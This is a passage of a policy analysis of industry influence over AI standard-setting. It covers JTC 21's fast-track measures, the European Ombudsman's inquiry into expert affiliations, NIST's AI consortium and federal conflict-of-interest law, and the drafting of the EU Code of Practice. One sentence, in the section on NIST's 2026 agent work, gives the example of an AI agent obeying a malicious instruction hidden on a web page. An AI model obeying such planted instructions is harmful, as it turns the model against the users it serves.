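First, the boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish the six most delayed drafts, after which the working groups would receive the texts "for information and final comments". A company expert in such a group has fewer colleagues to persuade, and experts outside it see the wording only when it is nearly settled. But this also gives company experts outside the group fewer opportunities to delay a clause they dislike by objecting repeatedly.

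The effect therefore depends on who is in the group. In their announcement, the boards require only that members already be active, and do not mention balance between interests or declarations of interest. This requirement is not neutral. ETUC complains in its slides that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part in standards work.

Leaders of several of the AI projects objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they asked CEN and CENELEC to restore consensus-building and criticised the use of handpicked experts. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, says several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

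The second measure allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. The ordinary rules already permit this, but only if the committee has accepted no technical changes. Unlike those rules, the measure deferred comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a loophole during the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the loophole in it, and the Commission could then give it legal effect.

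Skipping the vote would also remove one opportunity for companies to weaken a clause. Ordinarily, their experts can do this when the working group helps revise the text after public comment. Without the vote, the enquiry draft becomes the standard, so the early drafting would matter even more. For six standards, the boards had just asked a small group to finish that drafting.

### How CEN and CENELEC applied the measures

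JTC 21 softened the first measure. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the chair responded to experts' concerns by drawing up an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders. A month later, the Commission backed the measures at JTC 21's full meeting and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* for December 2025. By then a drafting team was rewriting the cybersecurity standard, because the Commission had found that the previous draft did not qualify for legal effect. The team may have been one of the October groups, though ETUC does not call it that.

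Working group experts could still challenge an editor's decisions, but they had little time to do so. According to ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* for February 2026, they could ask for reconsideration of the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight until 4 January 2026, and the group reviewed the requests on 7 and 9 January; for the draft on accuracy and robustness, the deadline was 27 January and the review began the next day. This timetable is hard for volunteers with other jobs, particularly just after Christmas. ETUC's newsletters do not name the members of the drafting teams or their employers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the teams were balanced.

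JTC 21 first tried the second measure on the draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard. Working Group 2 had unanimously agreed the draft on 14 October 2025, but when the enquiry closed in January, the draft had missed the thresholds for both members' votes and population and had attracted 1,288 comments. Without a positive vote, JTC 21 could not use the shortcut. The project editor proposed answers to the comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March for experts who wanted to contest those answers.

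National bodies can therefore stop a text even when every expert present has agreed on it. It is less clear whether those that voted no were trying to check company influence, because ETUC gives the result but not the reasons. They might have found the draft too demanding, too weak or unclear.

EN 18286 did go to a Formal Vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* confirms that the standard passed, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date the standard takes legal effect.

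The enquiry draft's scope covered the "maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The final scope drops "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that supply or put into service high-risk AI systems. Both changes seem to narrow the scope, though they may just bring it closer to the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part in their work, so the public cannot see who asked for the changes.

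The shortcut does not seem to have produced a standard under the AI Act yet. A 2026 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists EN 18286 as published and the standards on risk management and on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development. If either of these receives a positive enquiry vote, JTC 21 could publish it without answering the comments.

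## European Commission oversight and the Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards

CEN and CENELEC do not require company experts to declare their interests, so the European Commission is the main public check on clauses written to suit an employer. It orders the standards, follows the drafting and decides whether the finished text gets legal effect. Its controls cover the text and the general mix of participants, but they do not require anyone to find out whom an individual expert works for. That gap led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

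### The request and the progress reports

The Commission first uses a standardisation request to tell the standards bodies what to write. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request on AI in 2023, before lawmakers had finished the AI Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one that covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A request from the Commission protects against the crudest form of bias, leaving out a subject. If the Commission asks for a standard on human oversight, JTC 21 cannot drop the subject just because developers find it expensive. But the request leaves the wording to the experts, so it would not stop a developer's engineer from changing "shall" to "should" in a clause on independent testing.

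CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months. The Commission told the Ombudsman that these reports must describe how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of those affected, including smaller firms and societal groups. A report might therefore show that consumer groups had stopped attending, but it would be less likely to show that one company dominated a working group, because CEN and CENELEC report on their own conduct and their internal platform does not record experts' employers. They could truthfully report ten experts from ten countries without knowing that one multinational employed five of them.

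The Commission also funds civil society and small-business groups, which helps them challenge a biased clause even if nobody has identified the bias. Across all fields of standardisation, it gives the consumer association ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million. But ETUC's grant has to cover far more than AI, and the Commission accepts that long projects and the cost of taking part still hold these groups back.

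### Officials in the room

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. The officials attend full meetings and working groups, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text.

These officials are well placed to catch an expert who misreads the Act in an employer's favour, and can do so before the wording is settled. They have less influence over a clause that is lenient but lawful. The Commission says it can insist on proper procedure and a text that meets the law's requirements, but may not otherwise interfere in the technical content. Its officials also see only what happens in the meetings, not how a company briefs its staff beforehand.

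### The February 2025 review and the final assessment

In February 2025 about a dozen officials, some from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the outside consultants who often assess standards. For AI, the Commission has decided to do the final assessment itself, with the same checklist.

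The checklist calls for requirements that are consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests should be reproducible and show compliance in a way that others can verify. Requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

This checklist is a good defence against vagueness. A developer that wants to decide for itself how much testing is enough would welcome a clause calling for "suitable" tests, and a reviewer using the checklist should object to it. The main problems the officials found in February 2025 were of this general kind. They concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope, rather than whose interests a clause served.

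A clause that is precise but lenient would be much harder to catch. For example, the working group could require developers to run a fixed set of in-house tests that anyone can repeat, but set a low pass mark. The Commission also checks whether a standard guarantees the level of protection that the law requires, which could expose the low pass mark. But where the Act requires only an "appropriate" level, reviewers need to know what a stricter test could achieve, and the people who know this best may be the company experts who chose the lenient one.

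The criterion about products could count against independent testing, since a duty to hire an outside tester applies to what the company does, not to the product. Reviewers may not read the criterion so strictly, and they could hardly do so for a quality management standard, which is about how a company organises itself.

The Commission has refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for compliance with the Act's rules on quality management, but it is under strong pressure to accept the remaining drafts. According to a recital in the European Union's *Verordnung 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, late standards and other delays have made compliance more burdensome than expected. Sending back a finished standard would add to the delay, so the Commission has a reason to tolerate a clause that is merely weak.

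### Objections and the Commission's own rules

Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation. This procedure is useful when a weakness appears only in use, for example if systems that comply with the standard turn out to discriminate. But the objector must show that the text falls short of the law, and proof that someone with a conflict of interest wrote it would not be enough. A campaign group must first persuade a government or the Parliament to object. The Commission also rules on objections to a standard that it approved itself.

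As a last resort, the Commission can issue common specifications itself under Article 41 of the AI Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any, but said it might publish guidance to fill gaps left by the delays and would reconsider common specifications if a finished standard failed its assessment. This power should discourage experts from blocking a standard altogether, because the Commission could go ahead without them, but it doesn't address weak standards that pass the assessment.

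### Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint

The dispute began in December 2024, when Corporate Europe Observatory was finishing its report on AI standards and sent the European Commission a list of questions. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) confirmed that minutes and a list of participants existed, but said that data protection and copyright prevented their publication. It also said that anyone interested could join through a national body, and that the Commission was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it.

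One question was whether hosting JTC 21's February 2024 meeting in its Dublin office gave Microsoft a conflict of interest. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue, and that a university had hosted the next meeting, in Bath. Lending a room gives a company no say over the text, so this looks like an apparent conflict at most.

In May 2025 the group asked for documents showing the experts' affiliations, and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before it had received an answer. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, and made four demands:

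- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- It should ensure that consultants publicly declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The minutes and working documents of the committees and working groups should be public.
- The Commission should further improve the balance of societal interests.

The second demand goes further than the first, because a consultant's affiliation does not reveal the client.

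The Commission answered the request for documents on 28 August. It said its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of that answer but did not.

### The inquiry

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility was hard to reconcile with recent case law. She also noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems.

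In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission largely dropped its denial. It recognised its "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and said that the complainant had quoted its earlier statement incompletely. It conceded little on transparency, repeating that it held no documents showing affiliations and arguing that drafts are not yet part of EU law.

The first of these points is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's answers from January 2025, in which it said it had access to a list of all of the more than 200 registered members. Both statements may be literally true, since the list does not give members' employers. If so, the Commission has been supervising the drafters without any systematic record of whom they work for, and someone would have to collect the affiliations before they could be published.

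The European Commission also rejected the comparison with its expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that if JTC 21 applied the same rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it does not apply to disclosure, because an engineer can name an employer, or a consultant a client, and still take part. The Commission treated the expert-group rules as a single package, though it could have adopted the disclosure rules without the exclusion. Its only comment on publishing the groups' composition was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

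In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the standards work, but said that important issues remained, particularly transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

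European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to bring in more civil society groups. But Anjinho stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and issued "a series of suggestions", which her office's summary of the outcome does not list.

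The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. This does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced or that its experts have no conflicts of interest, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and has no authority over private standards bodies. The Ombudsman's suggestions can therefore reach CEN and CENELEC only through the Commission, which is free to decline them. The Ombudsman supported Corporate Europe Observatory's general aim of more transparency but did not order the publication of any information.

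### Does the public have a right to know who drafts?

Corporate Europe Observatory bases its argument on the two court judgments on harmonised standards. It argues that if the finished standards form part of EU law, the process of making them must be open and follow the rule of law. It says the Commission must ensure this because it plays a central part in the system, and that there is an overriding public interest in knowing who the drafters work for.

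The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not law either. It concludes that the 2024 judgment creates no overriding public interest in releasing these documents, and that without such an interest it must protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The Commission is right about the status of drafts, and the complainant is too quick to apply an argument about the finished text to everything that came before it. But the Commission's conclusion is too strong. As the European Ombudsman pointed out in April, the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. The judgment does not require their disclosure, but a public interest in them could rest on other grounds. A bill before a parliament is not law either, and people have good reason to want to read it while they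 can still object. The Commission pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry. This helps critics who can spot a weak clause unaided, but they still can't find out from the enquiry who proposed the clause.

Commercial harm is a better argument for withholding nearly final drafts than for withholding a list of the drafters' employers. National bodies sell standards, so free copies of the drafts might cost them money, but the list seems unlikely to. Data protection does not rule out the list either, since it could name organisations without naming people, as Danish Standards already does for its own committees.

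The argument from timing has also weakened since February, because the Commission has cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, and can no longer call it a draft. The Commission could still argue that the minutes of the meetings where the standard was drafted will never be law.

Even a complete legal victory might have brought Corporate Europe Observatory very little, because a right of access to the Commission's documents is useless if none of them show the experts' employers. A more promising route would be for the Commission to make CEN and CENELEC collect and publish this information, plausibly through a standardisation request, which already obliges them to report on representation. The Commission noted in the 2025 request that CEN and CENELEC had accepted the previous one, although they might resist a new condition that many of their experts disliked. The inquiry suggests that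 the standards bodies sometimes provide information when asked, since the Commission obtained documents and further information from them for Anjinho's team to inspect.

### The revision of the standardisation regulation

A change in the law would be firmer than a condition in a request, and the Commission is now seeking to replace Regulation 1025/2012. During the consultation, KAN, the German occupational safety body, welcomed several options the Commission was considering, including a guaranteed minimum level of participation for societal groups in committees that the EU helps to fund, stronger voting rights for those groups, and more transparency about everyone involved in developing standards.

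Participation and voting rights would increase opposition to company experts without requiring anyone to prove a conflict of interest. ETUC would gain a great deal from having a vote. The transparency option comes closest to the demand for published affiliations, but how well it met that demand would depend largely on whether it also covered consultants' clients.

The Commission had published its proposal by 7 October 2026. Adach welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the changes are meant to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation.

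The proposal aims to involve more small firms and speed up drafting, but neither aim is a rule on disclosure or conflicts of interest. Adding small firms would dilute the influence of the largest developers, but the small firms' experts would also work for companies. Faster drafting could make bias harder to catch if it leaves outsiders less time to object. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the proposal and can amend it, so the final law may or may not make experts disclose their employers or clients. The 2012 regulation stays in force until the new law applies.

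## Company researchers in NIST's AI consortium and drafting projects

In the United States, government employees at NIST draft the guidance, decide which comments to accept and publish the result under the agency's name. Companies can try to influence them by joining NIST's research consortium, attending workshops and commenting on drafts. Companies can also help prepare "zero drafts", early texts that NIST hands to private standards bodies. A criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to the NIST employees but not to the company researchers who advise them.

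NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a law can give companies a legal reason to follow it. Texas's AI law, as passed in 2025, can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI.

### The consortium and CAISSI

The consortium began with a Federal Register (2023) notice inviting organisations to apply. In February 2024 NIST (2024) announced the first members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, joined provisionally. NIST called the group the AI Safety Institute Consortium, after the institute it had just set up to test advanced models.

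Both bodies have since changed their names. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and recent NIST titles use "SI" instead of "AI".

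On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader scope that includes promoting the use of American AI. NIST says the consortium has brought together more than 280 organisations, and MeriTalk lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among them. The number of active members may be lower, because existing members must sign an amended agreement and NIST did not expect work to resume "in earnest" until August.

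The consortium does joint research in six task groups, on subjects such as evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center works with the rest of NIST on guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. CAISSI also tests models and negotiates voluntary agreements with their developers.

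### What consortium members agree to

A developer that wants its researcher in a task group sends NIST a letter of interest describing its intended role, its expertise, and the products, data or other capabilities it will use. NIST estimates that the letter takes about five minutes to complete. NIST screens all applicants and selects from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, so no rule requires a balance among participants.

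Members then sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that lets a federal laboratory do research with outsiders. NIST gives its template to qualifying applicants, and the federal CRADA statute sets several of the terms.

Only organisations, including foreign ones, can join NIST's AI consortium. The *AI Consortium FAQs* state that the agreement must name every individual who contributes, even informally or temporarily. NIST therefore knows which organisation each participant comes from, though it may not know a consultant's clients. CEN and CENELEC's internal platform does not record participants' organisations.

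Consortium members can contribute expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure or meeting space. For example, a charity could offer expertise in governance, and a developer could offer access to its models. If a group has only one member's model to test its methods on, it will depend on that member's goodwill. The statute does not let NIST pay outside members under a CRADA, so the charity must also fund its own staff.

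NIST cannot disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that a consortium member supplies under the agreement. It can also keep some jointly produced results confidential for up to five years. These protections make it easier for a developer to share an embarrassing test result, but outsiders may then be unable to check the evidence behind a recommendation.

If a NIST employee helps to invent something under the agreement, the statute requires NIST to offer the collaborating members licensing rights that together amount to an exclusive licence in an agreed field. A member could therefore acquire a commercial interest in a testing method that NIST later recommends.

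NIST does not ask applicants to list their clients, funders or shareholdings in the letter of interest, and its published conditions do not include a recusal rule. The CRADA statute addresses conflicts of interest on the government's side, by requiring agencies to review their standards of conduct for their own employees. A researcher who works for an AI developer can join a task group on testing without declaring that the employer would have to pay for the tests.

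NIST is stricter about what members say in public. The amended agreement limits them to a fixed statement about their participation, though they may also repost NIST's own announcements. They must send drafts of outside articles to NIST for clearance. Part of the purpose is clearly to stop companies from advertising a government endorsement. But NIST has also promised that the consortium's work will be "open and transparent", and a campaign group that saw a company weaken a text would have difficulty saying so publicly while still a member.

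### The law that binds NIST's employees

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know will affect their own financial interests. It could apply, for example, to a NIST scientist who drafts a clause on independent testing while owning shares in a developer that would have to pay for it. The section also covers the financial interests of the employee's spouse, minor children and outside employer, and of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful.

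The scientist can sell the shares, stay out of the matter or ask for a waiver. The appointing official can grant a waiver only after the scientist fully discloses the interest and before the scientist works on the matter. The official must decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the scientist's work. Regulations also exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares. That exemption does not cover private-company shares, which are a common form of pay at AI start-ups.

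The law may not apply to every piece of AI guidance. A "particular matter" must focus on specific parties or an identifiable class of them. Guidance for the few companies that build the most powerful models probably qualifies, but general advice to all AI users probably does not. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the employee's finances. An employee could argue that voluntary guidance costs a developer nothing until it chooses to comply, although that argument would be weaker if a state law rewarded compliance.

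Senior officials file public financial reports. Many others file confidential ones, which government ethics officers review and have the authority to act on. The public may therefore never see an ordinary author's interests.

Temporary staff and secondees fall under different parts of the system:

| Person | Does section 208 apply? |
|---|---|
| Permanent NIST employee | Yes |
| Temporary expert appointed as a "special government employee", for up to 130 days in a year | Yes, and the outside employer's financial interests count |
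| Secondee from a university or eligible non-profit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Yes |
| Guest researcher without a federal appointment | Generally no |
| Company researcher in the consortium | No |
| Person who comments on a draft | No |

A developer's engineer could therefore suggest wording for the testing clause as a consortium member. If NIST appointed the same engineer as a temporary expert, the engineer would probably need a waiver to work on that clause, because the employer's costs would count as a personal interest. The law treats the two roles differently because its purpose is to protect decisions made with public authority, and a NIST employee can reject whatever the engineer suggests as a consortium member.

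That protection is only as good as the employee's ability to judge the suggestion. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It has also had little stable leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, as Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in July that Fall was resigning after three months and that NIST's director would oversee the centre. (Separate rules limit what officials may do before and after government service.)

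Section 208 also covers only private financial interests, not an agency's own reasons to please an industry. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and wants it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An employee who owns no shares could still reasonably conclude that NIST would not welcome costly requirements.

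Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more prominence and money. The article gives no example of a finding being changed for a company.

### Does the advisory committee law reach the consortium?

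The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to groups with outside members that a government agency sets up or uses to get advice or recommendations. The agency must give each group a charter and make its membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It must announce meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, and make minutes and working papers available. The Act also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests.

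These duties would change the consortium considerably, because first-come, first-served selection is hard to reconcile with a duty to balance points of view. But the Act probably does not apply to the consortium as a whole, because the courts have read it narrowly. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a bar association committee that the government consulted about judicial candidates. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a covered group needs some organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Government regulations also exclude groups whose members only exchange information or give individual advice.

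NIST can argue that consortium members do research together under contract and do not advise it as a body. This argument fits most of the task groups, but it is weaker for the group on evaluation methods, which will "identify and prioritize gaps, barriers and open questions" in the field. If that group's members agreed on a ranked list and NIST used it to set its own priorities, that would look much like collective advice. NIST could reduce the risk by taking each member's views separately and doing the ranking itself.

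Even if the Act applied, company experts could still take part. Agencies can appoint people to advisory committees as representatives, who openly speak for an industry or another group and are not covered by section 208. They can also appoint special government employees, who must give their own independent judgement and are covered. An official can waive section 208's ban for special government employees on advisory committees after finding that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The Act would make the consortium more balanced and open while still letting a developer argue its case.

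### Tracing the guidance on misuse risk

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers general-purpose models that someone could use to cause serious harm, for instance by developing a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024. A 2023 executive order by President Biden had called for guidelines of this kind, so the decision to write about this subject did not depend on a company's proposal.

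The consortium had existed for months when the draft was released for comment, and its members had regular contact with NIST. In those conversations, members could have influenced the draft in their own interest before there was any text to compare with later versions. Anyone could then comment on the draft until 9 September.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) submitted its recommendations on the last day. Its staff members Abbate and Lekas praised the draft for acknowledging how hard it is to predict a model's performance at scale, to link a measured capability to real harm and to evaluate safeguards. These problems are real, but pointing them out also helps any developer that prefers flexible advice to a firm expectation, because it is hard to insist on a test that nobody yet knows how to do well.

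In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a longer second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST said the revision drew on comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The new draft added an appendix on existing ways to measure misuse risk. It also gave more attention to openly released models and to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

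The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, says NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". Makers of open models had an interest in both of those changes because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and a test of marginal risk makes a release easier to defend if similar information is already online. But academic researchers had also argued for measuring marginal risk, which is a sensible way to estimate how much harm a release would cause. The Alliance's statement is evidence that it got much of what it wanted, but it does not establish that NIST made the changes because the Alliance asked, or that the changes made the guidance worse.

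Tracing a particular sentence is also difficult because NIST, unlike an ISO committee, did not have to respond to every comment. Federal rulemaking law does not require agencies to do so when they issue voluntary guidance, so NIST could accept a company's suggestion or reject a critic's without explaining why. Outsiders can request NIST's correspondence under the Freedom of Information Act, a right they do not have with CEN and CENELEC, but NIST can withhold confidential business information.

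The second draft is still the latest version. Trump revoked Biden's order within days of the draft's publication, and NIST's list of CAISI publications shows no final text as of December 2026. The delay benefited developers that disliked the guidance, since an unfinished draft carries less authority. But the change of government is enough to explain the delay, and there is no public evidence that a company asked NIST to stop.

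### Zero drafts and the balance principle

Company researchers come closest to writing the text of standards through NIST's work on zero drafts. NIST defines these as preliminary, "stakeholder-driven" drafts that are as thorough as possible and that it will submit to private-sector standardisation. One of the consortium's task groups is preparing zero drafts on testing and evaluation, which is likely to affect a developer's costs more than any other subject.

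A zero draft could become the starting text for an international standard if the American national body submitted it with a proposal to ISO and IEC. A developer's researcher might then comment on the zero draft as a consortium member, revise it as an American expert in an SC 42 working group and help decide the American vote on the result. Other organisations can also take part in each step, but few charities could afford all three.

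The government's main statement on balance in standards work is Circular A-119, which the White House budget office last revised in 2016. It directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own wherever practical. The bodies that produce such standards should have five attributes:

- **Openness:** interested parties can take part on fair terms, and the procedures are transparent.
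- **Balance:** a broad range of parties is meaningfully involved, "with no single interest dominating the decision-making".
- **Due process:** participants get adequate notice, time to review drafts and access to one another's objections.
- **Appeals:** someone impartial hears procedural complaints.
- **Consensus:** the body seeks general agreement and considers objections fairly, much as at ISO and IEC.

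The circular sets no maximum share of seats and does not require experts to disclose their interests. It also warns government agency representatives against exerting undue influence in standards bodies.

These principles cover the private body that receives a zero draft but not the consortium that helped to prepare it. If developers dominated the task group on testing, a well-balanced committee could receive a draft with the main choices already made. The committee could still rewrite it, but would need the time and expertise. NIST could lower this risk by publishing each zero draft with a list of the organisations that worked on it and the changes they requested.

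### The 2026 work on AI agents

In early 2026, NIST began an initiative to make AI agents secure, widely adopted and able to work with one another. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing the web or running code. NIST's drafting procedure is easier to see in a related draft on attacks against machine learning systems, which NIST (2026) published on 9 November. NIST based that draft on a literature review, its own experts' research and "conversations with experts" outside the agency. The comment period closes on 18 December.

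The draft mainly supplies definitions and a classification of attacks. NIST intends the terminology to inform later standards, and a definition can help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden on a web page, its developer may prefer to call it an outsider's attack, while a customer may call it a product defect. NIST's announcement does not name the experts or their employers, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the experts in those conversations leaned towards one view.

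Companies also help to set the agenda before NIST drafts anything. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended a workshop in May 2026 on how to handle AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST used their views to draw up a list of future work, including an update to its advice on responding to cybersecurity incidents and possible new resources for model developers. A large public workshop is harder for one company to dominate than a small drafting group, but it gives each participant little chance to contest a detail.

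CAISSI's own newer draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), invites comments until 22 February 2027 on how to measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system. The choice of method matters to developers because a test that finds less uplift makes a model look safer to release. NIST's staff will decide which suggestions to accept. Section 208 may bar staff members who own shares in a developer from that decision, but it will not require commenters to reveal who paid for their comments.

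## Independent chairs and company input in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Thirteen outside experts, serving as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. About 1,000 participants, including the companies that build the models, commented on the drafts. Company experts help to write ISO and CEN standards, but they did not write the Code. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, chose the chairs and ran the process.

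The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies, and can expect more requests for information.

### From the first call to the final text

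The AI Act gave the drafters only nine months. In July 2024 the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* invited applications from anyone who wanted to take part or chair a working group. A public consultation opened the same day and brought in 427 submissions, which the chairs used for their first draft.

The participants formed a plenary, which the AI Office divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Of these, one covered how to identify and assess the risks, another how to reduce them by technical means, and the third how a company should manage them internally. The groups met online and, unlike working groups at ISO or CEN, only discussed the text.

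Most of these steps appear in the timeline on the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its page about the drafting:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens the call and the consultation |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with two weeks for written comments |
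| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, followed in January by working group meetings and provider workshops |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, followed by more meetings and workshops, with written comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, more than two months after the legal deadline |

The Commission published no draft between March and July 2025, although the chairs kept hearing from participants in those months. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when a clause changed during that period or who asked for the change.

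The AI Office told participants to look for common ground, but the chairs did not need their agreement. The final text only had to reflect the submissions "as far as possible", and nobody voted on it. The chairs could therefore keep a clause on independent testing that every developer disliked, which a convenor at CEN would find much harder.

Developers also had influence over the text because they could refuse to sign it. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes how Meta's top lobbyist threatened not to sign without significant changes, and how Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the two groups that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". Google eventually signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose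 AI Code of Practice* does not list Meta as a signatory, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Independent chairs can ignore a company's comments, but if they ignore too many, they may produce a strict code that no company signs.

The chairs were also more independent of the companies than of the Commission. The Commission's AI Office appointed them, gave them legal advice and later assessed, together with the member states, whether their text was adequate. Anyone who could not persuade the chairs could appeal to the Commission instead. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government did so in April 2025, in a letter objecting to the Code.

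### What the chairs had to declare

The AI Office chose chairs for their expertise, their ability to do the job and their independence. Its call required chairs to have "no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity, and to undertake to act in the public interest. Applicants had to submit a CV and declare "any direct or indirect interests" related to the drafting.

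ISO also requires disclosure, but it lets people with a conflict of interest continue drafting. The AI Office asked about conflicts before it appointed anyone, when it could still choose someone else.

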